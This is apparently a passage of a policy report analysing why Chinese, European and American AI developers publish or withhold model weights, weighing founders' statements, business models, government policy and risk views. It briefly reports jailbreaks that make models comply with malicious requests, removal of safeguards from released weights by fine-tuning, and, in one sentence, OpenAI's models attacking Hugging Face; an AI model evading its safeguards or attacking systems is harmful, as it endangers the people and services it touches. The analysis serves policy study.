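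It is less clear how Mistral responds to evidence of danger. It takes cyber misuse seriously enough to train its models to refuse harmful requests and to consult state authorities, but it treats attackers' growing use of AI as a reason to give defenders an open model. Mistral has done more than Meta to disperse power in ways other than open release. It has offered customers private copies of its models, and it gave selected testers capabilities that it withheld from the public. It treated that restricted access as a step towards publication, though it could have kept those capabilities restricted.

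The decision rule, b + w·c − r + s > 0, helps separate the effects of the two beliefs. Suppose the ordinary benefit of a release (b) and the power it disperses (c) are 2 each, Mensch's weight on dispersed power (w) is 0.5, and his risk estimate (r) is 0.5. With no private gain or loss (s), the score is +2.5. Mistral would still publish if he stopped caring about who controls AI, because the score would be +1.5. If he kept that concern but put the risk at 3, the score would be zero and Mistral would hold back. A private loss of 3 would stop a release even if he held both beliefs, as seems to have happened with Mistral Large.

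With other numbers, a stronger concern about power could outweigh a high estimate of risk. But someone who feared both American control and catastrophic misuse would have good reason to prefer private copies, which would protect European users from a foreign supplier without giving everyone else the model. Mensch's low estimate of risk removes the main reason to stop at private copies. When publishing costs Mistral little, that estimate may well be enough on its own to lead it to publish, whereas his concern about control probably would not be.

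## Why do Chinese companies release their models?

When Mistral published Large 4 in October 2026, customers could already download stronger models from China. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, all publish models near the open-weight frontier. All four operate under the same government and face the same shortage of advanced chips and the same fierce price competition. But they earn money in different ways, and they don't all publish their best models.

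| Company | Business | Published | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Research company that also sells API access | Its main language models, up to V4 and V4.1 Flash | Nothing stronger than the published models, according to its founder |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up that sells subscriptions and API access | Kimi K2 in 2025, then K2.5, K3 and K3.1 Pro | Its earlier flagship models |
| Alibaba | Retail and cloud computing group | Qwen models of many sizes | Flagships such as Qwen3-Max |
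| Zhipu | Listed company with many state customers | GLM-4.5 in 2025, then GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Its flagship of early 2024, GLM-4 |

### What DeepSeek's founder said in 2024

Liang Wenfeng made his fortune with a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which at first paid for all of DeepSeek's work. He rarely speaks in public, but ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a July 2024 interview in which a journalist asked how the company would protect inventions that it gave away. Liang replied that the advantages of closed companies are temporary, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's own advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate, which competitors couldn't get by downloading its models.

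Liang said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing models and papers, and that engineers feel a sense of accomplishment when others build on their work. He described open source as more of a cultural act than a commercial one. When the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek would switch from open to closed models, as OpenAI and Mistral had, Liang said it would not, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

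Part of his purpose was to have China contribute to technology. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from what others invented. He thought Chinese chip makers struggled partly because they lacked a technical community and got their information second-hand.

One of Liang's reasons is unclear because translations of it differ. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says that openness gives a company a cultural attraction, which sounds like a way to recruit. A Reuters story carried in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* translates the same remark as "soft power", which sounds more like influence over others.

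### What he told investors in 2026

By May 2026 Liang was raising money from outsiders for the first time. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article by 李 and 温 (2026) in China's *National Business Daily*, summarises a leaked record of his meeting with investors. He told them that openness was DeepSeek's original intention, but he also thought it would help the company succeed commercially.

The record should be read with some caution because nobody has published the audio and DeepSeek has not confirmed the text. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) describes it as a 42-page document that software transcribed from a recording and AI then tidied up. The document doesn't identify the speakers, and a note in it warns of possible errors in names and numbers. However, an institution that invested in DeepSeek told *National Business Daily* that the record was genuine, and TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes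 AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported the main message in May, two months before the document spread online.

Liang's commercial argument depends on DeepSeek's low price. DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its servers in ten months, which he called a sixfold profit. That is consistent with a server lasting about five years. At the same price, a rival host that downloads the model but handles only a quarter as many requests on the same machine would need 40 months to recover the server's cost. It would also have to pay for electricity and staff, and the model would go out of date, so it has little reason to offer the model. If DeepSeek charged ten times as much, the same host could recover the server's cost in four months at that price, and could easily undercut DeepSeek.

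Liang therefore told investors that openness did not reduce DeepSeek's revenue. This holds only while DeepSeek can run its models more cheaply than anyone else, and a large cloud company might match its costs. DeepSeek also gives up revenue by keeping its price low, since Liang said that customers would use about as much if he raised the price by half or even doubled it. DeepSeek might have charged more if its models were closed, because other companies could not host them and compete on price.

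He seems to accept this. 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that he called openness a way of giving up profit that makes the company's staff prouder and more united. He also predicted that history would abandon anyone who tried to keep all the gains from AI. He thought openness suited a company of DeepSeek's size and did not fear that competitors would use its weights to overtake it, because small start-ups lack the resources for frontier research and large companies struggle to organise it.

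DeepSeek still has to earn money to survive, Liang says in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of selected questions and answers. He says it could live on API sales if technical progress stopped. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that business customers are DeepSeek's largest source of revenue. In early 2025, DeepSeek estimated the return on serving its R1 model at 545% above cost.

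The two accounts can be reconciled. In 2024 Liang had no investors to please, so he did not invent his commitment to openness for them. In 2026 he had to show investors that openness would not ruin the company, so he had every reason to present it as good business. But he also told them that he would not maximise profit. That statement worked against his fundraising, so it deserves more weight than his claim that openness costs nothing.

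### Moonshot's shortage of computing power

Moonshot did not start with Liang's commitment. In an early 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, its founder, Yang Zhilin, described the company as combining OpenAI's technical idealism with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its Kimi assistant became popular that year for handling long texts. A 2025 news story, *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave*, reports that Moonshot's standing fell after DeepSeek released R1 in January. Moonshot then published Kimi K2, which Chen describes in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* as an attempt to keep an edge over rivals such as DeepSeek.

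Yang's public case for openness is mostly about adoption. In a March 2026 speech in Beijing, summarised in GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he said that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a new standard and that hardware makers often had to prove their products on them. Chip makers therefore have a reason to make such a model run well, and the model benefits from their work.

Moonshot also gained a prominent user abroad by releasing its weights. *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative* (Tunguz, 2026) describes how Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, built its flagship model on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi. A customer like Cursor might hesitate to depend on a small Chinese supplier's service, but with the weights it can train and run the model itself.

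Another reason is that a published model can run on all the hardware that other companies have bought, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Krywko (2026), *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. This is more attractive to Chinese developers because American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022. Moonshot, for example, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. It still published the weights on 27 July, according to Chang (2026), *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

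Suppose Moonshot can serve 100 customers and 150 want to subscribe. If 40 of them move to other hosts once the weights are public, 110 remain, so Moonshot still sells everything it can supply, though it gives up the chance to raise its prices. A company with spare capacity would lose sales when customers left, so publishing its best model costs Moonshot less than it would cost OpenAI or Meta.

### Alibaba's small models and Zhipu's doubts

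Alibaba's reasons are more modest. Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Qwen, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that much of the release policy had come about by chance (abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). His team had built a model with 1.8 billion parameters for its own experiments and considered it almost unusable, but a junior colleague wanted to publish it so that students without much computing power could do their research and graduate on time. Phone makers later asked for a slightly larger model, and the team made one.

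Users helped in return by pointing out the models' shortcomings. Lin recalled that people outside the company noticed that an image model shifted the rest of a picture when it removed a person, a fault his team would never have thought to look for. Korean developers told him that Qwen understood no Korean, and friends in Pakistan told him that they needed Urdu. Better language support brought more users around the world.

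Unlike smaller companies, Alibaba can also use free models to attract customers to its cloud business, one of the largest in China. Lin said much of his team's work was closely tied to that business's customers. A developer who starts with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it, or pay for the closed flagship. Lin's story about students may well explain why Alibaba published a weak model, but not why it withheld its strongest.

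Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said at the same conference that Chinese developers were releasing open models partly to make themselves feel good. He said the gap between American and Chinese models might be widening, because the best American models were mostly closed, although some people thought that Chinese models had overtaken them. But he valued the feedback that releases brought. When users complained that GLM-4.5 could not write a working copy of the game *Plants vs. Zombies*, Zhipu collected realistic programming tasks and trained the model on them.

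Liang told investors that openness was DeepSeek's original intention and that Zhipu's openness was not quite the same. He was talking about a competitor, and Tang might describe Zhipu differently. But in 2024 Zhipu sold GLM-4 as a service while publishing a much smaller version, which looks more like Alibaba's policy than DeepSeek's.

### Low prices at home and customers abroad

Competition reduces what all four companies can earn from closed models, so they give up less profit by publishing them. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered a model for about one yuan per million tokens (word fragments), roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their own prices. In 2026 Liang told investors that China still had far too many companies building large models, and that no model company would be able to keep most of the profit.

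Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, added at the Beijing conference that American businesses are more willing to pay for software, so many Chinese teams look for customers abroad. There they compete with better-known companies, and some buyers worry about sending data to China. Buyers who run an open model on their own machines don't have to send it there. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned Krywko that this only partly solves the problem, because outsiders can't examine how developers trained the model and might not know whether it sends data back.

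Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the spread of Chinese open models has raised concern in Washington. A company that publishes its weights to win American users may therefore provoke restrictions that keep it out of the American market.

### What the Chinese government wants

China's leaders publicly support releasing models openly. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source, collaboration and sharing, and for preventing a "new historical injustice in AI". After K3 came out, an editorial in the state newspaper *China Daily*, *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026), linked the model to the common good.

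Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, gives a more strategic reason in 看看新闻Knews' *Kimi K3全面开源 打破闭源AI垄断格局* (2026). He argues that whoever provides the most widely used infrastructure can set the rules, and compares open models to Android, which gained a larger share of the phone market than Apple's closed system. On this view, openness spreads AI to more people and also gives China more power over how they use it. Someone worried about concentrated power in general would welcome the wider access but distrust China's added power.

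Government money is a smaller factor, at least for DeepSeek. According to Sinocism (2026), the national AI investment fund put one billion yuan into the company's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion. Liang contributed 20 billion. He had told investors that the government would not give him a single cent, which ChinaTalk interprets as reassurance that he would manage their money carefully.

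The Chinese government stated its policy most clearly on 16 October 2026, when the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

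The draft favours open models but gives the state a say over new ones. The exemption covers models that are already public, which no government could recall. If future releases need even a simplified licence, officials could refuse one for a model they consider too dangerous or too useful to foreign competitors. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal did not end frontier releases.

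None of this shows that the government orders companies to release their models. Alibaba keeps its flagship models closed and Moonshot once did the same, which would be hard to explain if release were compulsory. Because the state supports open models, releasing one carries less political risk and may earn a company goodwill. Companies therefore gain more from a release, but state support doesn't determine whether they release a model.

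### The dispute over distillation

American officials' accusations suggest that distilling American models helps Chinese companies afford to give away their own. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) that three US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

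Sources disagree about how much distillation helped. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who says Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Peng treats the accusation as the latest American attempt to contain China, after the restrictions on chips. Liang told investors that the remaining gap comes almost entirely from computing power, and that even 50 billion yuan would not be enough for him to train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

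If the accusation is right, it helps to explain why these companies lose little money by publishing their models. A company that distilled some of its model's abilities from a competitor's has less research spending to recover. That would support the self-interest explanation, but only weakly, since a company could also distil a model and keep the result closed.

Distillation limits what closed developers can achieve by being careful. A company that trains a model on Anthropic's outputs and publishes the weights gives some of the same capabilities to people whom Anthropic has banned. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) describes a renewed fight over whether the US government should restrict open models because of unauthorised distillation, and argues that it should not. A government could instead try to stop the distillation itself, which would slow such releases without banning publication.

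### What the companies have said about risk

Liang does not share Mensch's doubts about advanced AI. He told investors that once models can learn continuously, they will be able to do almost everything people can and develop their own successors. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of such systems never came up in the four-hour meeting. A founder who thought the danger was great might be expected to mention it, but the investors had come to hear about strategy and returns.

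DeepSeek has written about more ordinary dangers in its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. In the paper's safety evaluation, the company rated the model on its own as moderately safe, similar to a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the filters used on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek acknowledged that users can trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, that its reasoning makes those instructions more workable, and that further training can remove the safeguards from a publicly released model. DeepSeek therefore knew that people who downloaded R1 would get the less safe version. The evaluation covered harmful answers far more thoroughly than catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

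Yang came closest to addressing fear of AI. At the Beijing conference he quoted an answer from his own model, Kimi: giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and fear must not stop progress. That is an argument for building powerful AI, and someone could agree with it and still keep the weights private. ChinaTalk cut the conference transcript by about half, so other remarks about danger may have been left out.

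Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before releasing the model. It would have had little reason to do this if it saw no risk in publishing them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, set out more demanding standards in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025. It defines red lines that no model should cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use, one above it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a developer should suspend work on a model that crosses a red line.

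The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line. In biology and chemistry, however, it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line. This result is hard to reconcile with open release, which makes controlled deployment impossible. But the framework is voluntary, and the findings do not show what DeepSeek or Moonshot concluded about their own models.

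Official rules have dealt less with such dangers. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025, does discuss loss of control and help with weapons, and warns that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it. The framework is guidance, so companies don't have to follow it.

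The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D− in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Meta also got a D, and Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. Companies score higher for publishing their policies and evaluations, so one that did careful work in private would score badly. CAISI tested models' behaviour directly in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

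A missing or narrow assessment of risk is different from a low estimate. Others can correct a low estimate if the company shows its reasoning, but a company that has not studied the danger may act as if the risk were zero. In the earlier example, five developers each estimate the value of a release that is actually worth −1, and there is a 58% chance that at least one of them publishes. If one of the five considers only the benefits, it is certain to publish, however carefully the other four judge the release. Comparing estimates would not help, because that developer has no estimate of the risk to share.

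Companies may also have risk estimates that they keep private or share only with officials. The limited public record is therefore weaker evidence for the low-risk explanation than a clear statement like Mensch's would be.

### How each company fares on the three tests

DeepSeek offers the strongest evidence that values matter. Between 2024 and 2026, it took outside money and began earning more from businesses, and 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, reported that it planned a stock market listing. Liang still promised to publish the same models that DeepSeek runs for its customers, whereas Meta and Mistral both held back their best models when they had something to sell. This comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's commitment, because Liang thinks he can publish without losing revenue. Nobody yet knows what he would do if a cheaper host took his customers.

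Liang also expresses different values from Zuckerberg. He talks about scientific pride, affordable AI and China's contribution to technology, and says little about the danger of a few companies controlling AI. Giving auditors and several governments access to closed models would address that danger, but it would not give his researchers the pleasure of seeing others build on their work. Testing whether a company welcomes other ways of dispersing power therefore reveals little about him.

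DeepSeek kept releasing its models after it had described how people could misuse R1. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang promised never to go closed and made no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Zuckerberg did make that exception in 2024. Either Liang doesn't expect such a model or he hasn't said what he would do about it.

Moonshot looks more like a company following its interests. It turned to open weights after losing ground to DeepSeek, and Yang's arguments are about standards and adoption. It kept publishing once K3 was in great demand, which a simple commercial explanation would not predict, but it lacked the chips to serve all those customers anyway. The commercial explanation would be harder to defend if Moonshot had enough chips to serve everyone and still published its best model. Moonshot responded to danger by changing what the model learned and then releasing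 it, so it seems to take cyber misuse seriously but not to see it as a reason to withhold the weights. In his known remarks, Yang doesn't address other ways of spreading power.

Alibaba's choice of which models to release fits self-interest best. It gives away models that attract developers to its cloud and charges for the flagship. A company worried about misuse might make the same choice, since stronger models are usually more dangerous, but Lin explained what to publish in terms of students, phone makers and customers, and did not mention misuse in the translated talk. Alibaba plausibly releases small models out of concern for wider access, since they help people who can't afford large ones, but that concern evidently does not extend to publishing every model.

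Zhipu is the hardest to judge. It kept publishing strong models after its stock market listing in January 2026, so shareholder pressure did not stop its releases, but they also advertise the services it sells to businesses and state bodies. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Zhipu signed the same promise as Mistral to publish a framework for severe risks, but it was not on METR's list of the 12 companies that had published one by late 2025. By signing, Zhipu accepted that some models may be too dangerous to release, but it had not yet set out which ones.

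## Did the companies that keep their weights closed see greater risk?

The low-risk explanation requires that companies releasing their weights estimate the risk to be lower than companies keeping theirs closed do. Mensch's talk of science fiction is evidence only of the first group's views. Evidence of the second group's views has to come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose leaders have warned of catastrophe for years while selling access to closed models.

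A warning about AI in general doesn't show how much risk an executive sees in a particular release, though. Suppose one executive, X, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks that publishing a particular model's weights would add 0.01 percentage points. Another, Y, puts the chance at 1% but considers published weights the most likely cause, and so thinks the same release would add 0.05 points. Y sounds much less worried about AI than X, but Y's estimate of the risk from this release is five times as high.

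### Two statements in 2023

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The Decoder pointed out that LeCun and Meta were missing from the list of signatories.

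Supporters of openness published their own statement that autumn. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called the idea that only tight, proprietary control can protect people from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The signatories included Mensch and two of his Mistral colleagues, as well as LeCun and Joelle Pineau, both of Meta. None of the first 82 signatories listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an employer.

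The two lists divide the companies much as the low-risk explanation predicts. But the statements are about different questions, and a person could agree with both. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and the security expert Bruce Schneier signed both. The extinction statement doesn't mention weights. The supporters of openness concede that people can abuse open models, but argue that public access and scrutiny make the technology safer. They also acknowledge that they disagree among themselves about how to release open models.

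Emad Mostaque signed the extinction statement even though his company, Stability AI, had published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion. This was not necessarily inconsistent, since an image generator has little to do with extinction. He could fear future AI and still see little danger in Stable Diffusion.

Commercial interest probably did not create the closed developers' concern about risk. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) recalls that Altman and Amodei were publicly worrying about runaway AI in the 2010s, before either had a closed language model to sell. That worry did not always lead to secrecy. When Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, they announced that they would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code. OpenAI's best models had become both more dangerous and more valuable by the time it stopped publishing them,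 so the change of policy doesn't show whether the danger or the commercial value mattered more.

### What the releasers promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to adopt common safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework describing which risks it considered intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

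OpenAI, Google and Anthropic joined, but so did Meta, Mistral and Zhipu. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi also joined, and its chief executive used the announcement to reaffirm that it would open-source its language models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. MLex (2025) reports that the chip maker Nvidia, the AI developer Magic and the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined the following February.

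Meta, Mistral and Zhipu thus agreed with Anthropic, at least on paper, that a high enough risk should stop a release whatever its benefits. But each company sets its own thresholds, so companies that make the same promise can still disagree about when it applies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, responded to the agreement by praising the company's latest open model, Llama 3, and the safety tools published with it. He evidently saw no conflict between the promise and Meta's release policy.

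A company's absence from the list is harder to interpret. DeepSeek was little known outside China in May 2024, and nothing in the announcement indicates whether the two governments approached it, so its absence is weak evidence that it thought the risk was low.

### The letter of July 2026

Two events made open weights a political issue in Washington in July 2026. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering sanctioning Chinese developers of open models over the alleged theft of American technology. The attack alarmed members of Congress, who proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models.

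Twenty-five companies and groups replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. They asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, which they said spread the gains from AI, keep prices down and save customers from depending on one supplier. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but thought that relying on a few closed models was also dangerous, because such models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect and each becomes a single point of failure.

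OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described them as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI's leaders were still friendly to the letter. According to 机构调研记, Altman said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters the day before that having more models was a good thing.

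Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that OpenAI and Google joined the signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter's updated list includes both companies, along with Amazon and SpaceX. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August. The organisers had not softened the argument to attract them, and the text OpenAI and Google signed holds that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

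OpenAI and Google signed a letter agreeing with Meta and Mistral about the safety of open weights, but they kept their flagship models closed. The low-risk explanation doesn't easily account for this. They may have signed for political reasons, since David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly championed open weights. They may also believe that open weights are safe in general but that their own strongest models are exceptions. In either case, they could sign without changing what they release, because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model.

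### Where Anthropic agreed and disagreed

Anthropic published its position on 27 July in a post by Amodei. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and he replied that it had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

| Question | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open weights? | No | No |
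| Do open weights help competition and customers? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| Can a developer undo a release? | No, and modified copies are hard to trace | No, and safeguards are very hard to apply |
| Does openness make AI safer? | It may be one of the best ways to do so | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Does wide access help defenders? | Yes, because they need models comparable to the attackers' | Not necessarily, and biology may strongly favour attackers |
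| What should the law do about distillation? | Protect the technique and target unlawful uses | Stop operations on an industrial scale |
| What should happen before a release? | No premature restrictions | Mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models |

Amodei objects on practical grounds to a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, which Washington was considering. Legitimate American businesses are not the people most likely to misuse a model, and a terrorist could still download the weights. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, and he wants developers to test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

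The dispute is largely about the burden of proof. The letter's signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", and they object to assuming that closed models are safer. Amodei objects to assuming that open models are safe, and would use tests to settle the question. The two sides could agree if both accepted a test result as a demonstration of harm.

Even if open and closed models faced the same tests, an open model could do worse than an equally capable closed one, because filters and account bans don't prevent misuse of a downloaded copy. Amodei allows that this could change, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open weights safer.

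His post also complicates the values explanation, because he fears concentrated power too. He worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether that government's models are open, since the worst one might be a secret model trained for the army. Zuckerberg fears control by a few AI developers, and Mensch fears control by American companies. Amodei may give dispersed power as much weight (w) as either of them but think that a release disperses very little of the power that worries him (c). He would then decide differently because of his forecast, even though he cares about freedom as much as they do.

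### Who wanted the option to slow down

The day after Amodei's post, employees of several AI companies published a statement about a different danger. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

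Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that Altman had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

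Staff of companies that release weights also signed. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) sorts a copy of the list from the first day by employer. Of the 1,134 people on it, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. One anonymous signatory worked at Mistral. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reports that by 30 July the list also included people from Hugging Face, Microsoft and xAI. The first name on the list is John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which developed the open model Inkling.

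Only about 5% of the signatories were from Meta, but they held senior posts. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, wrote that AI would soon exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence and bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk, also signed. Her position gave her the power to approve models under Meta's April framework. Meta released Muse Spark Open less than three months after they signed.

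The totals are a poor measure of how worried each company's staff were. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, so their employees had little to fear from signing. On the same day, Zuckerberg objected that predicting doom and centralising control was the greater danger, so anyone at Meta who signed was publicly disagreeing with the head of the company. The statement is addressed to the US government, so it provides almost no evidence of how worried researchers in China were.

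A person can also support pacing without opposing open weights. A government might slow the development of the strongest models while companies kept publishing the weights of weaker ones. OpenAI endorsed both texts within a few days and said it hoped to work on the tools for pacing with other developers and the open-source community.

The company heads still differed in the autumn. In September, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for pacing AI development that month. Zuckerberg said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. The leaders of the closed developers therefore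 seem to take catastrophe more seriously than Zuckerberg does, though some of his senior staff agree with them.

### What closed developers stand to gain

A company that sells access to a model loses customers when someone publishes one that is nearly as good. Axios argues that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and their margins would shrink if AI became a commodity. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* puts Anthropic's valuation in May at $965 billion, much of which presumably depends on customers continuing to pay premium prices.

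Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei admitted that banning Chinese models would shield American developers from competition, but he opposed the ban. A company that cared only about revenue would have had reason to support it, or at least to say nothing.

However, the three measures he does support would also help Anthropic. Export controls on chips would slow its Chinese rivals, a crackdown on distillation would make its models harder to copy, and mandatory tests would be easier to pass with a closed model. Each measure also follows from the dangers he describes, so it is impossible to tell from his support whether fear or commercial interest came first. The tests would at least apply to Anthropic too, and could delay its launches.

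Self-interest doesn't explain why Anthropic stood alone, since OpenAI and Google also sell closed models and both signed the letter. One plausible explanation is that Anthropic sees greater risk in open weights, as Amodei openly says he does. Another is temperament, since Axios describes Anthropic as more willing than OpenAI to confront others in public, even where the two companies don't differ much.

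Anthropic's older models would be a better test of its motives. A Claude model from 2023 is far weaker than what anyone can now download from Moonshot or DeepSeek, so publishing it would add almost nothing to the risk of misuse, and few customers would pay for it. By Amodei's account, publishing it would probably be a public good. Yet Anthropic offers its models only as a service. Fear of misuse is not a convincing reason to withhold a model that old, but Anthropic may want to keep its training methods secret or may have other priorities.

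### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They were weaker than the models it kept closed. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI two years earlier, and there is no sign that he had stopped worrying.

Competition seems to have prompted the change. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source, though not everyone at the company agreed. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. So he considered the same danger that Anthropic emphasises, and went ahead when the tests satisfied the company. Part of the reason, as AI Frontiers reported, was that gpt-oss was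 less capable than the best closed models.

The decision rule, b + w·c − r + s > 0, shows why this case is hard to use as evidence for either side. Suppose OpenAI gives no weight to dispersed power (w = 0). For gpt-oss, it estimates the ordinary benefit (b) at 1.5 and the risk (r) at 0.5, and expects no private gain or loss (s = 0). The score is 1, so it publishes the weights. For its flagship, it estimates b at 2 and r at 3, and expects lost sales to bring s to −2. The score is −3, so it keeps those weights closed.

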